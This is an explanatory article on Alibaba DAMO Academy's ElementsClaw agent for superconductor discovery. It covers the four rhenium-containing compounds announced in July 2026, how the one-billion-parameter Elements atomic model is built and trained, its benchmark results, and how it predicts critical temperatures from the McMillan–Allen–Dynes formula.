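# Alibaba's ElementsClaw agent and its four new superconductors

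## Superconductors, the search for them, and what Alibaba announced

ElementsClaw is an AI system for finding superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built it with Renmin University of China and physicists at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 3 July 2026, the partners announced the system and four superconductors that they had made and measured in the laboratory and describe as new. The highest temperature at which any of the four superconducts is about 6.5 kelvin (K), or roughly −267 °C.

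### Superconductors and the critical temperature

An ordinary metal resists a current because its moving electrons scatter off impurities and atomic vibrations, losing energy as heat. In a superconductor this loss stops, so a current in a closed superconducting ring can circulate for years with no power supply. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury cooled to about 4 K with liquid helium. A material superconducts below its critical temperature, or Tc. Physicists give Tc in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero and has steps the same size as Celsius degrees.

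Superconductors also expel magnetic fields, as Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld discovered in 1933. Zero resistance alone would not cause this. A metal that only lost its resistance would keep whatever field was inside it when it cooled, whereas a superconductor pushes a weak field out as it cools through Tc. Laboratories test for both properties because resistance can vanish along one thin thread of superconducting impurity, while a magnetic measurement indicates roughly how much of the sample is superconducting.

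Hospital scanners already rely on superconducting magnets. Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, lists power grids, quantum computing and high-speed maglev trains among the uses that better materials could transform. The main obstacle is that superconductors have to be kept very cold. Liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, is much cheaper than liquid helium, which boils at 4.2 K, so much of the field's history has been a search for materials with a higher critical temperature (Tc).

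Physicists understand well what causes superconductivity in the materials they call conventional. An electron passing through a crystal draws the positively charged atoms slightly towards it. The atoms are heavy and spring back slowly, so the electron briefly leaves behind a patch of extra positive charge, which attracts a second electron. The two form a loose pair. All the pairs in the material share a single quantum state, and scattering an electron out of that state takes at least enough energy to break a pair. Below Tc, the usual sources of resistance cannot supply that energy to the current. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer worked this out in 1957. Tc depends largely on how strongly electrons interact with the crystal's vibrations. Physicists call this strength the electron-phonon coupling, or λ, and can calculate it once they know where the atoms are.

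Two large families do not fit this account. The cuprates, which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered in 1986, are ceramics with layers of copper and oxygen. The iron-based superconductors, which drew wide attention from 2008, have layers of iron bound to arsenic, selenium or similar elements. In both, the electrons repel one another or interact magnetically in ways that the 1957 theory leaves out, and vibrations alone do not seem to account for the pairing. Physicists still disagree about how cuprates superconduct. McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, described new evidence of two quantum states competing inside them. Given that evidence, the "pseudogap", a partial loss of available electron energies in cuprates above Tc, may not help superconductivity, contrary to what some physicists had thought.

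The known values of Tc cover a wide range:

| Material | Tc | Pressure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium–titanium alloys (scanner magnets) | about 10 K | normal | conventional |
| Magnesium diboride, MgB2 | 39 K | normal | conventional |
| Iron-based compounds | up to about 55 K in bulk | normal | unconventional |
| Mercury-based cuprates | about 133 K | normal | unconventional |
| Lanthanum hydride, LaH10 | about 250 K | about 170 GPa | conventional |
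| Lanthanum–scandium hydride | 298 K | 250–260 GPa | hydride, as above |

The cuprate record at normal pressure stood for decades before physicists broke it. *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026) reported the latest normal-pressure record in July 2026. The last row is a claim from October 2025. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System* (Liu, 2025) reported that superconductivity began at room temperature, but only under high pressure. *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* (Dumé, 2025) gives that pressure as 250–260 gigapascals (GPa), about 2.5 million times atmospheric pressure.

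Alibaba's four compounds all fall below the first row. The system's design partly explains this. In the paper that describes ElementsClaw, *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductors Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their training data are unreliable for cuprates and iron-based materials, and that their screening assumes normal pressure, which rules out the high-pressure hydrides. That leaves mainly conventional superconductors at normal pressure, among which MgB2 has held the record, at 39 K, since 2001.

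### Why the search is slow

The 1957 theory explains why a known material superconducts, but nobody can use it to derive a recipe for a material with a desired Tc. Chang writes that scientists still lack a complete theory for predicting superconductivity and have had to rely on trial and error. One of the best-known rules of thumb, from the American physicist Bernd Matthias, links Tc in certain metal alloys to the average number of outer electrons per atom, with Tc highest near 4.6 and 6.6. The rule narrows the search but doesn't identify a specific compound, and it is less reliable for alloys that mix many elements.

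The number of possible compounds is enormous. Excluding the radioactive elements and the noble gases, a chemist has roughly 80 elements to work with, which give 82,160 different sets of three. Each set allows many proportions, and each proportion may allow more than one crystal structure, which is the arrangement of atoms that repeats throughout a solid. To describe a crystal structure, one gives the size and shape of the repeating box and the position of every atom inside it. A search has to cover structures as well as formulas, because structure can determine whether a material superconducts. Ordinary white tin, for example, superconducts below 3.7 K, while grey tin, made of the same atoms in a different arrangement, does not in bulk.

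Calculation can replace some of the laboratory work. The standard method is density functional theory (DFT), which computes a material's energy and electronic properties from quantum mechanics. DFT works with the density of electrons at each point in space, because no computer can exactly calculate every electron's effect on every other in a real solid. One term in its equations, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact form that anyone can compute with, so in practice every DFT result is an approximation. Improving that term is an open research problem, and Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to work on it in *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*. Calculating a Tc takes much more computation than calculating an energy, because the physicist must also work out how the crystal vibrates and how each vibration affects the electrons. Doing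 this for a few thousand crystals is a large project, and most groups could not do it for millions.

Another difficulty is the shortage of measurements that come with a clean, complete crystal structure, which a model needs if it takes atomic positions as its input. Chang and other reporters say that SuperCon, the standard database of measured superconductors, holds about 2,000 materials after decades of collecting. But Li and colleagues use that number for the *ordered crystals* in SuperCon, meaning those in which each atomic site belongs to one element, after duplicates are removed. The count leaves out the many disordered superconductors, in which two elements share a site at random. In *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery*, Itani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted 78,203 experimental records from the literature, covering 19,058 compositions, though many of these probably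 differ only in the amount of some added element. Experiments on superconductivity are therefore less scarce than the press reports suggest.

### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs are close to the right answers. A network trained on a few thousand DFT calculations can estimate the result of another in a fraction of a second, which makes it possible to screen millions of crystals. Its estimates cannot be expected to be better than those calculations, and they may be much worse for crystals unlike those in the training set.

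ElementsClaw is built around Elements, a network with one billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 125 million arrangements of atoms in crystals and molecules, then made specialised versions by training it further on smaller datasets, which is called fine-tuning. Elements-T predicts a crystal's critical temperature, and Elements-C sorts crystals into superconductors and non-superconductors. Elements-E estimates whether a compound is stable, and Elements-G proposes crystal structures for a given formula.

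A language model is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise papers and write code. ElementsClaw uses GPT-5, a language model from the American company OpenAI, to search the scientific literature. GPT-5 can find a report of a compound being measured in 1975, but it is not built to compute the forces between that compound's atoms. Elements is built to compute those forces, but not to search the literature.

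An agent combines such pieces. Its language model works towards a goal in steps, choosing an action, such as running a program or looking up a paper, and using the result to choose the next one. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts systems that "plan, act, and learn" across the whole process of discovery with models that each do one isolated task. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for their own design. They point out that a model that proposes stable crystals doesn't establish whether the crystals can be made, are toxic or have already been reported, and that a researcher has to settle these questions before attempting synthesis.

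### The announcement of 3 July 2026

DAMO Academy published the news on its WeChat account. *阿里达摩院：AI智能体发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (2026), a bulletin from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), reported the same morning that ElementsClaw had predicted 68,000 possible superconductors, that the team had synthesised four entirely new ones and confirmed that they superconduct, and that the data were open to other researchers. DAMO called ElementsClaw the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconductors.

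A fuller set of figures appears in 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, a report by Zhao Guangli for the newspaper China Science Daily:

- ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 GPU hours, that is, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 28 hours. This works out at about 24 crystals a second. The figure is for the screening, not for the training of the models.
- In telling superconductors from other materials, the system reached an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen superconductor above a randomly chosen non-superconductor, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.
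- The average error in predicted Tc was under 1 K. Li and colleagues test their temperature model against values of Tc that come from DFT calculations, so this is not a margin of error for laboratory measurements.

All four compounds are metallic and contain rhenium, a dense, rare metal. The other elements are zirconium (Zr), hafnium (Hf), scandium (Sc) and vanadium (V). 赵 also gives the announcement's short account of where each compound came from.

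| Compound | Tc | Origin, according to the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 6.5 K | found by analogy with similar structures |
| HfZrRe4 | 5.9 K | generated from scratch by the AI |
| Zr4VRe7 | 3.5 K | listed in a database with the wrong structure, which the AI corrected |
| Hf21Re25 | 2.5 K | overlooked in an existing database |

Four is a slightly conservative count. Li and colleagues also made HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8, which contain the same elements as HfZrRe4 in different proportions, and observed superconductivity in them near 5.9 K and 5.7 K, respectively. The three compounds appear to have been counted as variants of one material.

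Yu Rong, who leads DAMO's work on AI for science, told reporters that these were the first superconductors found by an AI agent and confirmed by experiments, and called the result an initial validation of the approach. Wenbing Huang, an associate professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, expected the agent to be useful for other materials, such as battery electrolytes, catalysts and thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. According to 赵, DAMO has made its predictions for all 2.4 million crystals free for researchers.

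Some of the coverage went further than the paper. *阿里达摩院：AI自主发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site iFeng, claims in its headline that the AI discovered the four materials "autonomously". Li and colleagues also use the word freely, but they describe human involvement at every stage. Users steered the agent through long exchanges of prompts, and someone manually checked the labels it had extracted from the literature. The synthesis was ordinary laboratory work, and ElementsClaw has no robot to mix powders or melt metals.

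Most of the paper's nineteen authors belong to the Gaoling School, or to DAMO Academy or Hupan Lab, both in Hangzhou, and one is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Three are physicists at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including Shifeng Jin, one of the five corresponding authors. This is a machine-learning project with a small experimental group attached, so much of the paper is about how well the models perform.

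### Publication record

Li and colleagues posted the paper in April 2026, more than two months before Alibaba publicised it, on arXiv, a server where physicists and computer scientists share papers before journal publication. They have revised it at least twice since posting it. No journal version was on record by early December 2026.

The work also appears in the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI, which met in Seoul that July. The entry, *ElementsClaw*, is probably for a talk in Alibaba's workshop, and almost certainly not for a paper accepted after review, although it does not name a session. Its abstract includes the phrase "Here we will present our recent work", which suits a talk better than a conference paper. Alibaba held its three-hour workshop on 6 July, the Expo day that ICML sets aside for companies before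 the main conference begins. In *AI for Science*, Rong, Xu and Zhao list superconducting materials among the workshop's topics, and the first two organisers, Yu Rong and Tingyang Xu, are corresponding authors on the ElementsClaw paper. Parts of the workshop have their own entries in the programme, as the listing for its closing panel confirms (ICML, 2026).

In the third version of the abstract, Li and colleagues lowered the reported critical temperatures of their two best compounds. The early versions gave 6.8 K for Zr3ScRe8 and 6.7 K for HfZrRe4, and the third gives 6.5 K and 5.9 K. DAMO's announcement in July already used 6.5 K as the highest value, so a figure of 6.8 K in an account of ElementsClaw probably dates from the spring.

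## How the atomic model Elements is built and trained

Elements takes a list of atoms and their positions and returns an energy, a force on each atom or, after fine-tuning, a property such as Tc. All four specialised tools in ElementsClaw start from this trained network, so a weakness in it can carry over to any prediction the agent makes about a crystal. Li and colleagues built the network by enlarging an existing design, *EquiformerV2* (2023), to one billion parameters and changing some of its parts.

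### From a crystal to a graph

The network works on a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point represents an atom and stores its atomic number. A line, or edge, joins two atoms within 12 ångströms (Å) of each other and stores the distance and direction between them. One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a metal are about 3 Å apart.

A crystal file lists only the atoms in the repeating box, or unit cell, and three lattice vectors along the box's sides. An atom near one face of the cell has neighbours in the next cell, so the program searches the cell and the 26 copies around it. If several copies of an atom lie within range, the program can draw an edge to each.

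Those edges encode the cell's size and shape only indirectly. Li and colleagues add three more edges per atom, called self-loops, which connect the atom to its copy one step away along each lattice vector. An earlier network, Matformer, used six such edges; using three keeps the graph smaller. In a test of repairing deliberately distorted crystals, self-loops cut the network's error by about 11% for both the atoms' positions and the cell.

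The settings limit each atom to 20 neighbours within the 12 Å cutoff, although a sphere of that radius in solid rhenium holds nearly 500 atoms. If the program keeps the nearest 20, as such programs usually do, an atom in a dense metal has direct edges only to atoms within 4 or 5 Å. Information from further away reaches it in stages, through the network's successive layers.

### Rotation and the twelve layers

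Rotating a crystal does not change its energy, but the forces on its atoms rotate with it. If X stands for the atomic positions and R for a rotation, the energy satisfies E(RX) = E(X) and the forces satisfy F(RX) = R F(X). The energy and Tc are invariant under rotation, and the forces are equivariant. An equivariant network has these rules built into its arithmetic, whereas a network that treated coordinates as ordinary numbers would have to learn them from examples of crystals in many orientations.

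EquiformerV2 does this by sorting the numbers that describe each atom into degrees. A degree-0 number stays the same under rotation, as a temperature does. Degree-1 numbers come in threes and form an arrow. In general, degree l has 2l + 1 components, which mix with one another in a known way when the crystal turns. Elements goes up to degree 4, which makes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 components. It keeps 200 versions of each, so 5,000 numbers describe each atom. Higher degrees help a network distinguish directions more finely, as *Generalizing Denoising to Non-Equilibrium Structures Improves Equivariant Force Fields* (2024) explains.

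Higher degrees require much more computation, though. The operation that combines features of different degrees without breaking the rotation rule is a tensor product, and the computation it needs grows with the sixth power of the highest degree. *EquiformerV3* (2026), the latest design in the series, says this limited the first Equiformer to low degrees. For each edge, EquiformerV2 first rotates the features so that the edge points along a fixed axis. Only rotations around that axis then matter, which simplifies the arithmetic, and the computation grows with the third power instead. The network then rotates the result back.

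An atom's starting features combine its chemical identity with a summary of the edges around it. Each of the 12 layers then updates them as follows:

1. The network computes a message along every edge, from the features of both atoms and the distance between them.
2. It decides how much weight each neighbour's message should get, a step known as attention. The weights come from degree-0 numbers, so in principle rotation leaves them alone.
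3. It adds up the weighted messages at each atom and passes the sum through a further small network.

After one layer, an atom's features reflect its direct neighbours, after two layers the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. Twelve layers could carry information across 50 Å or more of a metal. In their review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) report that models with three to five layers approach the accuracy of deeper ones on a leading benchmark. They advise caution about models that carry information much farther than atoms physically interact.

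One of two changes Li and colleagues made inside the layers adds each atom's starting features back in at the last two layers, to preserve information about its chemical identity. Their figures show that this reduced the error by less than 2%, from 21.97 to 21.61 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, although they describe it as a "precipitous decline".

The other change reduces the number of points at which the model applies its nonlinear functions. Every neural network needs such functions, but applying one separately to each component of an arrow would break the rotation rule. EquiformerV2 instead treats an atom's features as a pattern on a sphere, samples the pattern at a grid of points, applies the function at each point and converts the result back. Elements uses four points (2 by 2) instead of the usual 324 (18 by 18). In a trial with a small version of the model, the coarser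 grid cut memory use by 32% and training time by 16%, and the error fell slightly, from 22.24 to 21.61 meV per atom.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that exact conversion for degree 4 needs at least 10 points each way, so by the usual theory the coarse grid should not work. They suggest that it prevents the network from fitting noise. Four points cannot determine 25 components, so the step no longer follows the rotation rule exactly, and the predicted energy of a crystal may depend slightly on its orientation. They do not quantify this effect. It may not matter much in practice, since *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports state-of-the-art accuracy from models with no built-in symmetry constraints.

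### The training data

The team assembled 125.21 million structures from public databases, 85.1% of them crystals and 14.9% molecules. They call a structure stable if there is almost no net force on its atoms, and unstable if the forces would pull it into another shape.

| Part of the data | Structures | Main sources | What the network learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable crystals | 100.8 million | OMat24 | energies and forces |
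| Unstable molecules | 14.5 million | Transition1x, ANI-1x | energies and forces |
| Stable crystals | 5.75 million | NOMAD, Alexandria, GNoME | structure only |
| Stable molecules | 4.16 million | PCQM4Mv2, Transition1x | structure only |

OMat24, which Meta released in 2024, supplies four-fifths of the total. Meta produced distorted crystals by displacing atoms at random, simulating their motion, and saving the intermediate steps as a program relaxed a crystal towards a stable structure. It then calculated the energy and forces of each with DFT. The molecular datasets serve a similar purpose. Transition1x follows about 10,000 chemical reactions through the high-energy arrangements in which bonds break and form, and ANI-1x concentrates on molecular shapes that were hard for earlier models to predict.

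About 3.3 million of the stable crystals come from NOMAD, a repository of calculations by many research groups, 1.4 million from the computed database Alexandria, and 0.5 million from GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals. These crystals are stable only in a loose sense. For Alexandria, Li and colleagues kept only crystals with an energy above hull of at most 0.08 eV per atom, which limits how much energy a compound could release by splitting into others. For some smaller sources, they checked only that the forces on the atoms were small. A crystal can pass that test and still be prone to decompose, just as a ball can rest in a dip halfway down a hill.

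In this stage of training, the network learns which arrangements of atoms are plausible and what forces atoms exert on one another. Training doesn't involve superconductivity until fine-tuning, which introduces values of Tc.

### Two training tasks

For stable structures, the task is to remove noise. The program shifts every atom by a random amount, typically about 0.3 Å in each direction, and does the same to the lattice vectors of crystals. The network receives only the distorted structure and has to predict the shifts. To do this well, it must learn what a stable arrangement looks like and which way each atom should move to return to it. The task doesn't require energy values, so it can use any database of relaxed structures.

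In its original form, this task suits only structures near equilibrium. Shoghi, Kolluru and colleagues (2023) noted in *From Molecules to Materials* that it would have applied to less than 1% of their training data. In Elements, it covers about 8% of the data. The other 92% consists of unstable structures, for which the network predicts the energy and the force on every atom.

Elements calculates the energy of a molecule or crystal by adding up contributions from its atoms. It has separate output stages for the energies of molecules and crystals, and one output stage for all forces. The team rescaled the energies within each dataset because their scales differed greatly between databases.

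That output stage predicts the force on each atom directly. In physics, this force is the slope of the energy, pointing in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. A network can therefore obtain forces by differentiating the energy it predicts, but this slows each training step. Elements avoids that slowdown, but its forces aren't guaranteed to match the slope of its predicted energy. In a long simulation, mismatched forces can make atoms gain or lose energy without a physical cause. This matters less for ElementsClaw, which uses the network mainly as a starting point for predicting other properties.

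Training minimises one number, the loss, which adds up the average absolute errors with fixed weights:

loss = 1 × position noise + 1 × cell noise + 5 × (molecular energy + crystal energy) + 20 × forces

Forces get the largest weight. They also provide far more information per structure than the energy, because a 20-atom crystal cell has one energy but 60 force components. The weights don't directly measure importance, because the errors have different typical sizes.

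### Cost, scaling and mixed data

The full run went through the data twice in batches of 4,096 structures, or roughly 61,000 steps. It used 64 Nvidia H100 processors for 286 hours, about 18,300 GPU hours. This is a large job for a university group but not by the field's standards. Training Meta's UMA-M, a general atomic model with 1.4 billion parameters, took 129,024 GPU hours on newer H200 processors, according to *DPA4* (2026), which describes a rival family of models.

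To justify the size of Elements, Li and colleagues measured how the error in predicted energy falls with more data, parameters and computing power. They fitted power laws, in which multiplying one of these by a given factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. The error falls as D^−0.51, N^−0.164 and C^−0.252, where D is the number of structures, N is the number of parameters and C is computing power. In these fits, doubling the data cuts the error by about 30%, and doubling the parameters cuts it by about 11%.

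The scaling laws were fitted to small experiments. For the data law, the team trained a 28-million-parameter model on 0.25, 0.5 and 1 million structures and found errors of 37.0, 21.6 and 18.3 meV per atom. The first doubling of the data cut the error by 42%, and the second by only 15%. Under a power law, each doubling would cut the error by the same percentage, so the three points look more like a curve that is flattening out. They are weak evidence for the claim that performance shows no saturation, and the full dataset is 125 times larger than the largest one tested.

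The law for model size has better support. Five models with 28 to 544 million parameters were each trained on half a million structures, and their errors fall steadily with size, from 21.6 to 13.4 meV per atom. But the models differ in more than size, since the 147-million-parameter version has 20 layers and goes up to degree 6, while the two larger ones have 12 layers and stop at degree 4.

Another small trial tested whether mixing kinds of data helps:

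| Training data | Energy error (meV per atom) |
|---|---|
| Unstable crystals only | 21.61 |
| With molecules added | 21.12 |
| With stable structures added | 19.30 |
| With both added | 19.00 |

Stable structures account for most of the gain. Molecules improve the result by about 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that training across both domains is "essential". Shoghi and colleagues have stronger evidence that variety in training data helps. They found that a model trained on 120 million structures from a single catalyst database did worse after fine-tuning than one trained on a mixture 48 times smaller.

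A test on band gaps gives the clearest evidence that pretraining itself improves accuracy. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, which is zero in a metal. Without pretraining, increasing the model's size from 28 million to one billion parameters reduced the average error only from 0.24 to 0.21 eV. With pretraining, the larger model's error fell to 0.09 eV, compared with 0.127 eV for PotNet, the best earlier model in the comparison.

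### Results on standard benchmarks

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Elements on several public benchmarks and compared its scores with published scores for other models, which they did not run themselves. This is common practice, but it makes the choice of models important, and they left out a strong one called JMP. Shoghi and colleagues, then at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained this 235-million-parameter network on about 120 million structures in 2023. JMP already did what Elements does, with a similar amount of data, and it scored better on every test in the table below that both groups report.

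| Test | Elements | Best rival in Li and colleagues | JMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9: highest occupied level (HOMO), meV | 10 | 13.4 (GotenNet) | 8.8 |
| QM9: lowest empty level (LUMO), meV | 8.9 | 12.2 (GotenNet) | 8.6 |
| Matbench: metal or not (higher is better) | 0.963 | 0.952 (CGCNN) | not reported |
| Matbench: band gap, eV | 0.151 | 0.156 (coGN) | 0.091 |
| Matbench: perovskite energy, eV per cell | 0.0274 | 0.0269 (coGN) | 0.026 |
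| Matbench: dielectric | 0.294 | 0.271 (MODNet) | 0.249 |

QM9 contains about 134,000 small organic molecules. The two tests concern the energies of the electron levels that matter most in chemical reactions. Elements improves on GotenNet by a little over a quarter. Li and colleagues call Elements the first model to get both errors to 10 meV or less, but JMP had both below 9 meV in 2023.

Matbench is a set of tests on crystals. Elements ranks first among the nine models in the paper at telling metals from non-metals and at predicting band gaps. It ranks second at predicting the energies of perovskites, a family of crystals related to the cuprates, and on the dielectric test, where models predict a material's refractive index. The dielectric ranking means little, because scores vary by about 0.07 between test runs, three times the gap between first and second place. JMP, a model outside that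 comparison, has a much larger lead over Elements on band gaps, with an error 40% lower, even though it was pretrained only on small molecules and catalyst surfaces, with no bulk crystals.

Elements does best on the third benchmark, DPA-2, which tests energies and forces for atoms away from their resting positions. The benchmark's 14 datasets range from copper and titanium to water and drug-like molecules. Compared with six other models, Elements has the lowest energy error in nine datasets, ties for lowest in one, and has the lowest force error in 13. On a dataset of mixed-metal alloys, the kind of material closest to ElementsClaw's eventual targets, its energy error is 3.7 meV per atom, compared with 8.5 for EquiformerV2.

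One exception is forces on atomic clusters, where GemNet-OC has an error of 69.6 meV/Å and Elements 78.6, although Li and colleagues write that Elements "consistently achieves the highest accuracy" for forces in every category. Another is the energies of ferroelectric crystals, which have a built-in electric polarisation. Elements has the largest error of the seven models there, at 2.7 meV per atom against 0.6 for the best. All six rivals date from 2024 or earlier.

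### Atomic models in late 2026

The benchmark that most developers of such models now use is Matbench Discovery. A model has to relax about 256,000 candidate crystals and predict their formation energies, as *MatRIS* (2026) describes, and the organisers check which ones it correctly identifies as stable. To separate good designs from good data, one leaderboard admits only models trained on the same dataset. DPA4's developers listed its entries as of August 2026:

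| Model | Parameters | Stability score (F1) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA4-Pro | 25.2 million | 0.865 | 0.842 |
| EquiformerV3 | 30.3 million | 0.863 | 0.830 |
| EquiformerV2, direct forces | 31.2 million | 0.815 | 0.522 |

F1 measures how well a model finds stable crystals without mislabelling others as stable. The combined score also covers relaxed shapes and heat conduction, which depends on how smoothly the energy changes as atoms vibrate. The direct-force version of EquiformerV2 identifies stable crystals fairly well but does badly on heat conduction. EquiformerV3 also uses direct forces in pretraining, then switches to forces calculated from the slope of the energy for fine-tuning. DPA4 uses the slope throughout.

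The leading models here are about 40 times smaller than Elements. On a separate benchmark of organic molecules, *DPA4* reports lower errors for its 25-million-parameter model than for UMA-M, which uses only about 50 million of its 1.4 billion parameters at a time. A billion parameters is therefore neither unusual nor necessary for predicting energies and forces accurately. Lysogorskiy and colleagues conclude that the training data ultimately determine a model's quality. Elements' size may still help it learn a new property from a few thousand examples, since JMP's larger version did better than its smaller one on most such tasks.

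Li and colleagues report no Matbench Discovery score for Elements, so it can't be ranked directly against these models. They were close to being able to provide one, because they built the tool that estimates stability by fine-tuning Elements on two datasets, and the makers of one had filtered it specifically to exclude the benchmark's test crystals.

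## Predicting a critical temperature from a crystal structure

Li and colleagues found duplicates, labelling errors and missing structures in SuperCon, so they trained Elements-T, the version of Elements that predicts Tc, on values that physicists had calculated. These values all come from one short formula, whose assumptions limit what Elements-T can predict.

### The McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula

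William McMillan published the original formula in 1968. He solved the equations of pairing theory numerically for a range of inputs and fitted a simple expression to the answers. Philip Allen and Robert Dynes improved it in 1975. Li and colleagues use this form:

Tc = (ω_log / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ* (1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ is the electron-phonon coupling, a pure number. It is about 0.4 in aluminium, where the coupling is weak, and about 1.5 in lead, where it is strong.
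- ω_log is an average frequency of the crystal's vibrations, with more weight on those that affect the electrons most. Physicists usually convert it to kelvin.
- μ* (pronounced "mu star") is the Coulomb pseudopotential, which represents the repulsion between electrons. It works against pairing, but it is small because the atoms respond slowly, so the two electrons of a pair can attract each other without being close together at the same moment.

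To find λ and ω_log, a physicist first uses DFT to calculate the crystal's electronic structure. An extension of the method, density functional perturbation theory, then gives the frequency of each vibration and how strongly it scatters electrons. The physicist combines these results into a function called α²F(ω), which shows how much coupling there is at each frequency ω, and computes two integrals:

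λ = 2 ∫ [α²F(ω) / ω] dω

ω_log = exp{ (2/λ) ∫ [α²F(ω) ln ω / ω] dω }

Slow vibrations add more to λ than fast ones because of the division by ω. They also lower ω_log, which multiplies the whole formula, so making a crystal softer does not always raise its Tc. Magnesium diboride owes its high Tc to light boron atoms, which vibrate fast and still couple strongly to the electrons.

Take a metal with ω_log = 200 K, μ* = 0.1 and λ = 0.80. The top of the fraction is 1.04 × 1.80 = 1.872 and the bottom is 0.80 − 0.1 × 1.496 = 0.650, which gives a ratio of 2.88. The exponential of −2.88 is 0.056. Multiplying this by 200/1.2 gives a Tc of about 9.4 K. Other values of λ, with the rest unchanged, give:

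| λ | Tc |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.8 K |
| 0.48 | 2.1 K |
| 0.72 | 7.4 K |
| 0.80 | 9.4 K |
| 0.88 | 11.3 K |

The λ values within each group are 0.08 apart because that is Elements-T's average error in λ. An error of that size moves Tc by about 2 K in either direction for the metal in the example, and can more than double the predicted Tc of a weakly coupled metal with λ near 0.40. Tc is also proportional to ω_log, whose average error is about 24, presumably in kelvin. That would shift Tc in the example by another 12%, or 1.1 K.

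In most calculations, the physicist chooses a value for the repulsion term μ*, typically between 0.10 and 0.15, rather than deriving it for each material. Choosing 0.13 in the example lowers Tc from 9.4 K to 7.6 K. This form of the equation also leaves out Allen and Dynes's two correction factors for very strong coupling, which matter mainly when λ is above about 1.5.

Li and colleagues estimate that the standard calculation takes about two days for Zr2VRe3, a compound the team later made. Elements-T and the tools for classification and stability together take less than two seconds.

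### What Elements-T learns from

The values of Tc come from JARVIS, a public database of DFT calculations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Choudhary and Garrity (2022) describe how they added superconductors to it in *Designing High-Tc Superconductors with BCS-inspired Screening, Density Functional Theory and Deep-learning*. They could not afford the vibration calculation for every crystal, so they first selected those that the 1957 theory favours. They looked for a high Debye temperature, which indicates fast vibrations, and for many electron states at the Fermi level, the energy of the electrons that carry current. *AtomBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that reconstruct superconducting crystals, gives the number left after each step:

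| Selection step | Crystals left |
|---|---|
| All structures considered | 55,723 |
| Debye temperature above 300 K | 5,618 |
| Many electron states at the Fermi level | 1,736 |
| At most five atoms in the repeating cell | 1,058 |

Li and colleagues take 1,227 crystals from this source, so the set has probably grown since.

None of Alibaba's four compounds would have passed the last step. Even the simplest, HfZrRe4, has six atoms in its formula, while Zr3ScRe8 has 12 and Hf21Re25 has 46. To predict Tc for these compounds, the model has to apply what it learned from small cells to larger, more complicated ones.

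The JARVIS calculations also trade accuracy for speed. To calculate λ, a physicist samples the crystal's vibrations on a grid of wavelengths and directions. *AtomBench* calls the JARVIS settings "deliberately lightweight", with grids as coarse as 2 × 2 × 2 points, whereas Li and colleagues used 4 × 4 × 4 for their own calculation on Zr2VRe3. They also set μ* to 0.10, while JARVIS sets it to 0.09. In the worked example, lowering μ* from 0.10 to 0.09 raises Tc from 9.4 K to 10.0 K. That 0.6 K change is more than half of Elements-T's average error.

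The values of λ and ω_log come from a larger dataset, which Li and colleagues call DFT-EPC, after electron-phonon coupling. It has 8,241 structures from a search for conventional superconductors that Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques published in 2024.

The rest of the training data concerns how materials conduct. From the general JARVIS collection, Elements-T learns band gaps, electrical and thermal conductivities, and Seebeck coefficients, which measure the voltage that appears when one end of a material is hotter than the other. Like λ, these properties all depend on the electrons near the Fermi level, though none of them determines Tc. Far more crystals also have a known band gap than a calculated Tc. Li and colleagues argue that learning the properties together helps the model learn real physical relationships. They do not report a version trained on Tc alone, so their results cannot show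 how much the joint training helps.

For each crystal, the model returns ten numbers: Tc, λ, ω_log, the band gap, and six transport values, three for positive and three for negative charge carriers. Most crystals have known values for only some of the ten. The program fills the gaps with zeros so that every list has the same length, then masks them, which means that it leaves them out of the loss:

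loss = Σ m_k × w_k × (error in property k)

Here m_k is 1 if the dataset has a value for property k and 0 if it doesn't. Without this mask, the model would be trained to predict a λ of zero for any crystal whose λ nobody has calculated. The weight w_k is 20 for Tc, 5 for λ and the band gap, and 1 for every other property.

### Averaging over atoms

Adding up contributions from the atoms, as Elements does for energy, would be wrong for Tc. Twice as much material has twice the energy but the same Tc, so Elements-T takes the average instead:

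Tc = (1/N) × Σ y_i

where N is the number of atoms in the cell and y_i is the number that the network computes for atom i.

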